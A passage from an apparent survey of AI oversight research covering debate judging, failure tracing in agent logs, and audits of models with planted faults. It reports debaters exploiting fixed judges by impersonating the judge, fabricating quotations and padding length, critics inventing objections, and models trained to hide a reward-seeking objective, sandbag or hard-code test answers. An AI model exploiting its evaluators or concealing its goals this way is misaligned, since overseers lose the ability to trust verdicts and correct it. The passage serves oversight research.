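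Critics invented objections to correct answers in 1–2% of puzzle debates and 3–11% of programming debates. The researchers suggest that a wrong trace through a program is easier to make plausible than a wrong rule for a puzzle, which has to fit several worked examples. Critics approved wrong answers more often, in 7–20% of all debates. When judges follow such a critic closely, as they did in the successful pairings, most remaining errors probably belong in the first row of the table above. Records of debates in which the critic approved a wrong answer are the least helpful to an overseer, because they contain no objections.

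Sometimes a judge appears to be wrong because the test is faulty. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this largely to faulty tasks. One task was to generate a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked all three as wrong. An automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. The debate transcripts helped expose these problems, because two well-reasoned answers that both fail a test are a reason to check the test.

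The critic's opening message contained nearly all the information useful to the judge. In the three successful pairings, adding the later speeches changed 1% to 6% of verdicts and did not reliably improve them. An overseer who stores only the answer, the first critique and the judge's reasoning would therefore lose little for this purpose. However, in the $n=0$ case, the decisive objection came in the critic's last speech.

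### Training debaters against a fixed judge

These debates used models without special training. Training makes judging harder, because debaters learn whatever wins, including ways to exploit the judge's mistakes. In an encouraging early result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, with no such improvement after a lone consultant was trained to persuade the judge.

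Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked the judge's reliability throughout training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. It voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, $r$, and Bob's was $1-r$. The comparison runs had no Bob. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

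They measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ab-cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(b+d)(a+d)(b+c)}}$$

$a$ and $b$ count the judge's correct verdicts (right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected), while $c$ and $d$ count its mistakes (wrong answers accepted and right ones rejected). Perfect verdicts give 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth give about 0. Since the judge never changes, a fall in this number must come from a change in what the judge reads. That change may be a trick, but a model that improves at mathematics may also make subtler mistakes.

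Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy fell. The transcripts show that tricks were at least part of the cause. Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

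With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. A run that used the right answers as its reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that run and the one without Bob. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to accuracy staying near its peak, because an overseer without the right answers would not know when to stop training. Part of this stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

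Bob exploited the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, the judge favoured long text, so Bob's critiques grew until it won on almost every problem. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and the game became balanced. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers add some restriction of this kind. However, the limit can make errors harder to trace, since Bob may not have room to explain a subtle one.

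Even with a limit, Bob rarely conceded late in training. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on Alice losing, and this outweighed the instruction. Bob pointed to steps that Alice did skip, or complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. If a critic always objects, the fact that it objected is no evidence of an error, so an overseer has to assess the content of the objection. The judge ruled only on whether the final answer was right, so a verdict against Alice does not confirm the flaw that Bob named.

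Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to under fifty words, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. Alice's replies were flawed, with capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

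The researchers also tested whether Bob's ability or the judge's response was holding the debates back. They stopped training Alice and used the right answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but had difficulty getting the judge to agree. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or its votes too noisy, but Bob may also have been bad at explaining.

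Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with worse results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and exploitation of the judge increased. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its training problems, and the judge could already assess most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. Its problems were harder, and training updated all its parameters.

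A critic that has little left to learn about finding real flaws might well get more reward by inventing false ones. That would explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. In both, a critic's success with the judge is poor evidence that its critiques are sound.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players of prover-estimator debate. The estimator assigns a probability to each sub-claim, and the prover looks for a probability that is badly wrong. Guan and Hou used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and reading-comprehension questions about long passages. A stronger model checked the sub-claims. The estimator's penalty was the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to a sub-claim and $y$ is 1 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if it is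 false.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and in a sample debate it gave nearly every sub-claim a probability of about one half. The prover hardly changed from its starting model and often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou found problems in every part of the system, and these problems made one another worse. Incoherent sub-claims made the checker's verdicts noisy, the noisy verdicts gave the estimator poor labels, and the poorly calibrated estimator gave the prover little to learn from. They could not tell from the training curves which problem came first. They therefore suggest testing the parts one at a time, starting with the checker on claims with known answers, then the estimator on a cleaned set of sub-claims, and finally the prover.

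They argue that the failure is structural, because incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve, so the failure is only weak evidence against the protocol.

Their baseline measurements contain a different kind of error, which came from the software that read the players' output rather than from either player. In a few debates, the estimator did not produce a valid probability, so there was nothing to penalise and it appeared to get a perfect Brier score of zero.

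### What judges believed beforehand

A judge can also be wrong before the debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, which separates mistakes the judge had already made from mistakes the debate introduced. The study recruited 507 people in total for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

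Among people who judged a single debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard from one consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Its percentages are also consistent with a group of only 92 people, since the 507 participants were spread across all the experiments. When these debate judges were pooled with a group that went on to discuss the debate, 61% of judgments were correct, compared with 74% among judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Low confidence is therefore a sensible reason to recheck a verdict.

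AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be due to chance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew many of the facts, so a debate could add little.

The researchers also gave the same debates to single AI judges with true or false background beliefs, like those on their panels. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when its belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when its belief was false. Because the debaters' speeches were identical, this difference comes from the judge, or more exactly from its prompt, which asked it both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The judges may therefore have kept their views partly because they were following the first instruction.

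The source of an error is harder to establish with the human judges. The debaters argued assigned sides, so defending the false statement was not itself an error. A wrong verdict might mean that the judge ignored a good argument or that the honest debater made a poor one, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

People may also trust a model because it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this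 as support for its answer.

GPT-4 also suggested research questions to half the participants to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The remaining errors were therefore partly due to GPT-4's suggestions and partly due to participants who took a lack of contradiction as proof.

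In an earlier pilot with 192 people and a weaker model, participants who could talk to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read a short argument for each side reached 73%, and the model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they exchanged few messages with the model. The simplest explanation is that they answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. A judge who defers in this way provides no independent check, so any error in the verdict is the model's, even though the judge's approval makes it look as if someone had examined the answer.

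### Judges that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors limit how much a jury improves on a single judge, and they also limit how often disagreement exposes a faulty one. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability $e$, and the correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. If one judge is wrong, the chance that another is right is

$$(1-e)(1-\rho)$$

If two judges each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the second contradicts a wrong verdict from the first 80% of the time. This falls to 4% when their errors have a correlation of 0.95. Larger panels help less than one might hope. The last column below uses the beta-binomial model, in which some questions are harder than others for every judge.

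| Correlation between errors | A second judge contradicts a wrong verdict | At least one of four others contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 8% |

The higher values are realistic for panels made up of one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked each model several times to choose the better of two responses. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% as a panel of five. The beta-binomial model predicted the panels' accuracy to within 2 percentage points, while a calculation that assumed independent errors was typically off by 8 or 9.

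Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. Yang and colleagues did not measure these correlations on debate verdicts, but their result is a reason to be cautious about the eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. Repeated votes average out the judge's random variation, but they do not correct a weakness that Alice or Bob has learned to exploit.

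Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate with each other, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points when a weak judge was paired with a strong one. They do not attribute this gain to the discussion, because their program stored the verdicts but not the judges' full replies. When the program could not parse a first-round reply, it recorded a vote for response A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. Without the full replies, nobody can tell how many of the changes came from judges changing their minds and how many from these defaults.

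Testing a single judge can sometimes show that it is unreliable. When the researchers presented the same two responses in the opposite order, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its choice 32% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, did so 14.7% of the time. If one response is better, a judge that changes its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders, and the error is the judge's because the responses stayed the same. An overseer can run this check without knowing the right answer, but it misses any error that the judge makes in both orders.

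## Tests of failure tracing in the logs of AI agents

In the experiments with pairs of judges, nobody could tell why verdicts had changed, because the program had not stored the judges' full replies. Monitoring has the same limit, since how well a monitor can locate an error in an AI agent's run depends on what the log recorded. To test how well models can locate such errors, researchers collect logs of failed runs, have experts mark the agent and step at fault, and ask a model to identify both.

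### The first data set

Zhang and colleagues set this task in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on practical questions. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the question. These runs average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. They average about 50 steps, and the longest has 130.

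Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or nearly half an hour on each. If an agent had failed to find something online, the experts had to visit the same pages to check whether the information was there. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their initial labels, and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. With the halving method, the model cannot recover if it chooses the wrong half.

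Reading the whole log was the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log one step at a time was the best method for identifying the step responsible, and it was right 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over short and long runs, with and without giving the method the right answer to the question. On the short runs, GPT-4o found the right step less often when reading the whole log than it would have by guessing. On runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the right step.

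Even these poor attributions were useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the part of Magentic-One most often at fault, so a developer could have used them to decide which component to improve first.

### Scores of recent models

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published scores for newer models on the same data set:

| | Short runs, right agent | Short runs, right step | Long runs, right agent | Long runs, right step |
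|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Best GPT-4o result in each column, 2025 | 54% | 26% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The improvement is large, but the best models still missed the step in about half of the short runs and three fifths of the long ones. The 2026 percentages are consistent with tests on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by a single run in the last column.

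More elaborate methods have not done much better than this. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) compared its own method with ten earlier ones, giving every method the right answers to the Who&When questions. The best results were finding the right step in 55% of the short runs and 36% of the long ones. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With the original whole-log prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 3% of long runs. With A2P, a prompt that also supplies the whole log but guides the model through a causal analysis, it found the right step in 29%. It named the right agent almost equally often with either prompt. A model that understood the failure but miscounted the steps would produce this pattern.

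Accuracy is lower again on *LongRCA Bench*, whose 1,140 runs average 156 steps. The best method in Luo and colleagues' comparison found the exact step in 24% of these runs and came within five steps in 36%. The methods had no access to the right answers in this test.

Agent logs can be hard to trace for reasons other than length. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested one method on both agent logs and mathematical solutions. A model proposes the faulty step, and evaluators check whether it is an error, whether it is the earliest one that mattered and whether it decided the outcome. If their confidence is too low, the model tries again. With Claude Sonnet 4, the method correctly identified the faulty step in 85% of a set of mathematical solutions but only 52% of the short Who&When runs, although both average nine steps.

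This method is one of the few applied to both step-by-step solutions and agent logs, but the mathematical task was easier. Its labels mark the first error, so the method did not have to determine whether that error decided the outcome. About half of the solutions contained no faulty step, and the percentages suggest that the score includes them.

Zhu and colleagues also counted near misses, meaning answers within five steps of the correct one. With Llama 3.3, their method found the exact step in 44% of the short runs and came within five steps in 93%. The 93% figure means little because these runs have at most ten steps, so always answering "step 5" would score 100%. On the long runs, accepting near misses raised accuracy from 21% to 48%. This result is more informative because the eleven-step window covers only about a fifth of an average long log.

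### What a complete log adds

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read, so developers often cannot tell from them whether an agent reasoned badly or was given bad information. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone.

They built TraceElephant, released in April 2026, to supply the missing information. It has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a system in which a single agent repairs software. A small program between each system and its language model copied every request and reply, so the researchers did not have to change the agents themselves. An attribution agent based on GPT-4o could browse the full log and knew the right answer, or for software whether the tests had passed. It identified the responsible component in 65.9%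 of runs and the step in 30.3%. The researchers then hid parts of the same logs:

| What the attribution agent could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the input to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full log raised step accuracy by 76% in relative terms and component accuracy by 22%, compared with outputs alone. The runs and the reader were the same, so the difference comes from the log. The inputs to each step helped most with finding the step at fault.

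Knowing the right answer also helped, though less. Step accuracy with the full log was 30.3% with the answer and 26.1% without it. Developers can supply the answer when they test a system on solved questions, but an overseer monitoring real work usually cannot.

In Magentic-One, the method was much more accurate on errors that came late in a run. Chen and colleagues divided the system's runs into thirds and found step accuracies of 8% for errors in the first third, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last. An orchestrator that divides a task badly may cause no visible trouble until a search fails much later. Most of the responsible steps in this system come early, where the method was least accurate. For the other two systems, accuracy was roughly the same throughout the run.

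### Re-running a suspected step

A log shows what happened, but attribution also depends on what would have happened if a step had gone differently. TraceElephant includes the working systems as well as their logs, so a suspicion can be tested by replay:

1. The attribution agent names up to three suspect steps. For each, it describes the mistake and what the step should have produced.
2. The system repeats the run as far as the suspect step.
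3. The program that handles requests to the language model changes the input to that step, to steer the agent away from the mistake.
4. The system runs for three more steps. The method checks whether they match what the attribution agent expected and whether the old problem returns.

In the walking example, the changed input to the calculator might include the fact that a mile is about 1.6 kilometres. If the calculator then gives 19.3 km and 3.9 hours, the bad conversion caused the wrong figures that followed.

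Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220, but hardly changed component accuracy. Chen and colleagues stop each replay after three steps because many failures come from the system's design, so one correction may not rescue the task. Longer reruns also add more random variation. Their replay therefore tests whether a step caused the trouble immediately after it, but not whether correcting the step would have led to success, which is what makes an error decisive under the counterfactual definition.

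Running each task to the end would test that, but one rerun would not be enough. Suppose an uncorrected rerun from the suspect step succeeds 30% of the time. A single success after the correction is then weak evidence that the step caused the failure. If the correction had no effect, three successes in a row would happen only 2.7% of the time ($0.3^3=0.027$). An overseer would need several reruns with the correction and several without it.

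FAMAS, a method from 2025, replays each failed task many times. Zhu and colleagues report that it found the right step in 41% of the long Who&When runs, higher than any score above, but in only 24% of the short ones. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other methods that had no runnable public code, but could not match the published results.

### Following errors through the log

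Replay isn't always possible, because a website may have changed since the run or the agent may have sent an email that shouldn't be sent again. Several methods instead use a model to infer from the log how an error spread.

Liao and colleagues start at the final symptom and trace back through the steps that supplied its information. They then work forward through those steps, marking where an error enters, where later steps pass it on and where one of them corrects it. They also search separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and a model judges whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure. With GPT-4o, the method found the right step in 50.0% of the short Who&When runs and 32.8% of the long ones. Without the step-to-step error tracing, these figures fell to 13.5% and 1.7%. Without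 the search for loops, they fell to 33.3% and 31.0%, so that search helped mainly in the short runs.

*DCFA* draws a link between two steps if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one, in a model's judgement. It then estimates how much each correction would help. Let $S_i$ be the similarity between the right answer and the answer that a model predicts after the first $i$ steps have been corrected. The credit for correcting step $i$ is

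$$\Delta S_i=S_i-S_{i-1}$$

The method moves along the links from its initial suspect, towards the steps with the most credit.

In one run, the agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8 the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, and at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on unchecked. At step 12 the assistant made up a solution and answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. The method selected step 12 because it estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not been enough.

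That estimate may understate the effect of the early steps. The method calculates $S_8$ by correcting the first eight steps and leaving the later ones unchanged, including the invented solution at step 12. In a real rerun, the assistant might have read the complete definitions and not needed to invent anything. A method that holds later steps fixed will tend to attribute to them errors that began earlier.

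*DCFA* found the right step in an average of 44.8% of the short runs and 20.7% of the long ones across six models. It took about 300 seconds per run, compared with 15 for a single prompt. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Liao and colleagues, who used a different model and did not supply the right answers. Liao and colleagues' method also did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, finding about 40% of steps in the short runs. Part of its success may therefore depend on how well its prompts suit GPT-4o.

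When Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions, following dependencies brought little overall benefit. With one model, DCFA and the single A2P prompt both found 37.5% of steps across all the Who&When runs. With another, DCFA found 36.4% and A2P 40.8%. DCFA used more than ten times as much text as A2P with both models. However, it had the best score on the long runs with the first model, at 31%. The comparison did not include the method of Liao and colleagues.

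Luo and colleagues propose a method that also follows dependencies, but finds them with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. It links steps when one agent hands work to another, or when a distinctive number, name or quotation reappears. It then works back from the final result to select the linked steps, and shows them to a model in detail with a brief outline of the whole run. This method was the most accurate overall with every model they tried, with a step-level accuracy of 45% to 47%, and it used the least text. In a test with two of the models, providing the complete text of every step instead lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

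That result can be reconciled with TraceElephant, where fuller logs led to better attributions, because the rules that select the steps can only work with what is in the log. But showing the monitor more text can hurt. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that redundant material in a long run makes it harder to tell the original error from its consequences. It therefore makes sense to log everything and then give the monitor an organised selection, although the monitor cannot name the responsible step if the selection leaves it out.

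### When experts disagree

All these scores are based on the assumption that each failed run has one responsible step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* challenged that assumption in March 2026 with MP-Bench, a set of 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Three experts read every log and marked every step they thought had led to the failure, with no limit on the number. The researchers did not tell them what a correct strategy would look like. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames a different step from an analyst who thinks they could start by writing code.

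Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked as at fault, all three marked only 16%, and 56% were marked by just one. Pairs of experts disagreed about whether a step was at fault in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers conclude that models score badly on Who&When because it counts reasonable answers as wrong, not because the models can't do the task.

To test this, they had each model analyse a run three times and ranked the steps by how often it blamed them. They compared this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The models find many of the steps that experts mark, but the scores do not measure how often a model's first choice was right. The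 models were also newer than GPT-4o, so the change of measure may not explain all of the contrast with the 2025 results.

The experts who labelled TraceElephant agreed much more often. Chen and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Before any discussion, the experts reached 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

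Both findings can be true because the experts answered different questions. Suppose three experts all think that step 3 was the main mistake, and each also objects to a different step that the other two accept. They would agree completely if asked for the single responsible step, but if asked to mark every faulty step, they would mark four between them and agree on only one. The TraceElephant experts also had a definition that specified how to choose between an error and a later failure to catch it, which would have prevented some disagreements.

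The agreement figures may cover only some of the runs. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the three experts in the first round, but agreement can only be calculated for runs that at least two people labelled.

If alpha gave no partial credit for choosing nearby steps, a value of 0.64 means that two experts chose the same step in about two thirds of runs, because they would rarely agree by chance in a log of 20 or more steps. A model as good as a second expert would then score about 65%, and GPT-4o scored 30%. On this rough estimate, disagreement among experts accounts for about half of the model's shortfall from a perfect score, and the model's own mistakes account for the rest.

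Some failures have no single cause. Suppose an agent looks up two prices, gets both wrong and adds them together. Correcting either price alone still leaves a wrong total, so neither mistake is decisive, and Zhu and colleagues would class both as trivial faults. *DCFA* allows for such cases by choosing the step whose correction would help most.

A monitor can report a ranked list of possible sources of a failure instead of choosing one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* found that combining models from different developers gave better rankings than asking one model repeatedly. The steps that every model identifies are a sensible place to start repairs. A list is less helpful for deciding which component failed to do its job, because that depends on what each component was supposed to do.

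### Reading the model's activations

A model's stated answer may also leave out information that the model has computed. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven small open models by giving them the Who&When logs and recording their internal activations at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on runs with labelled errors. The probe gives each step the score

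$$s(x)=w^{\top}\hat{x}+b$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the list of activations after rescaling, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In a new run, the step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

In every test, the probe found the right step more often than the model did when asked. These are the results for the largest model in each of the three families:

| Model | Runs | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
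|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Short | 14% | 48% | 30% |
| Qwen 7B | Long | 7% | 29% | 11% |
| Llama 3B | Short | 22% | 46% | 35% |
| Llama 3B | Long | 7% | 29% | 25% |
| Gemma 4B | Short | 11% | 44% | 22% |
| Gemma 4B | Long | 7% | 21% | 18% |

The last column shows results for grafting, which tries to get the same information into the model's answer. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on, concentrate on the faulty step. Others strongly influence the step number the model writes. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and uses the result to adjust the second. It beat the best prompt in every test but usually did worse than the probe.

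Zheng and colleagues describe the difference between probe and prompt as a "knows-but-won't-say gap". Another possible explanation is that the probe learned patterns in the data set, since it was trained on labelled runs and the prompted models were not. In Magentic-One the responsible steps cluster near the start, so a probe could beat chance by favouring early steps, even if the activations contained no information about errors. The same applies to grafting, because the researchers used labelled runs to choose the attention heads. A probe trained only on each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the advantage comes from such patterns.

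Even if the advantage is real, an overseer would need access to the model's activations and failures that experts have already labelled to use it. The advantage may also be smaller in more capable models. The largest model the researchers probed has seven billion parameters, and its probe did slightly worse on the short runs than GPT-5.6 Terra did when simply asked.

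## Audits of models with planted faults

An alignment audit starts from a trained model that may not have caused any trouble yet, whereas tracing a failure through a log starts from one run that went wrong. The auditors want to know what the model does wrong and which part of its training caused it. A developer who learns only that a model flatters its users can warn them or delay the release. To keep the next model from doing the same, the developer needs to know whether the flattery came from the example conversations, the reward model or something else.

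An auditor can name a behaviour correctly without learning its cause. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 unwanted behaviours in copies of a Llama model, varying the training to make four versions of each, or 56 models in all. An auditor who reports that the model flatters the user would be right about all four flattering versions. But two of them first learned to flatter from sample conversations, and the other two from documents describing a flattering assistant. All four then had further training that taught them not to admit the behaviour and also included conversations that displayed it. So even in a laboratory model, the cause can be spread over two stages of training.

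### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They planted the fault in stages:

1. They trained a model on invented documents about systematic mistakes that reward models make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit some of these mistakes.
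3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The model also exploited mistakes it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a list of tricks. As far as the researchers could tell, its objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The successful teams examined the model's behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme.

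With only four teams, access may not be the whole explanation, since a different group might have succeeded through conversation alone. But Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues that also suggests that access matters. In that experiment, auditors who could only question the models could not identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

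The experiment also made the cause unusually easy to find. The documents described the fault in plain English, so a team that came across them could read what the model had learned and see where it had learned it. Ordinary training data seldom describes the faults it causes. If human raters slightly prefer flattering answers, for example, the cause is spread over thousands of ratings, none of which mentions flattery.

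### The 56 models of AuditBench

Human teams can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know what was planted. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator, as Bricken and colleagues had already done with the hidden-objective model. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target model and may have one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model checks whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each choice of tool.

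| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Agent supplies the first words of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
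| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target's internals, but they did not help the agent until a helper model supplied a wide range of prompts. Without this help, the agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that read or change activations did worse overall, though they sometimes helped substantially. For example, one of the 14 planted behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, where seeing features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. With each of two helper-assisted tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

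Different tools find different things, which an average can hide. With Petri's summaries, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. The summaries drew its attention to dramatic possibilities such as self-preservation, and it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. An overseer who can run two audits would probably do better to use two different tools than to use the one with the higher average twice.

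Sometimes the agent had the evidence it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. One model with a planted fault becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Another model writes code that passes the tests by hard-coding their answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles. When the target was steered towards honesty, it often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor can reproduce the behaviour.

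The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training not to admit it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these hardest models, nine of the twelve tools made the agent do worse than with chat alone, and the best tool improved on chat alone by only 2.1 percentage points.

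This is partly because a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can reproduce them. Text continuation with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, whichever training against admission they had received. In effect, the tool got these models to write something resembling their training documents, so it could recover the cause as well as the behaviour. A model that learned only from examples has no such text to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on twelve of the models, all with the milder training against admission, which may have widened the gap.

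The scoring makes the results look better than they would be for an overseer in practice. A run counts as a success if any of ten guesses is right, so the overseer could still have nine wrong guesses to rule out. The agent is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

### From a behaviour to its cause

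Training-data attribution tries to find the examples that made a model behave as it does. The most direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes. Since nobody can afford to do this for every example, researchers estimate the result. Suppose that $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters after training on $n$ examples, $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss (the training error) on example $z$, and $f(\theta)$ measures the behaviour in question. If training has reached the lowest possible average loss, removing $z$ changes the behaviour by approximately

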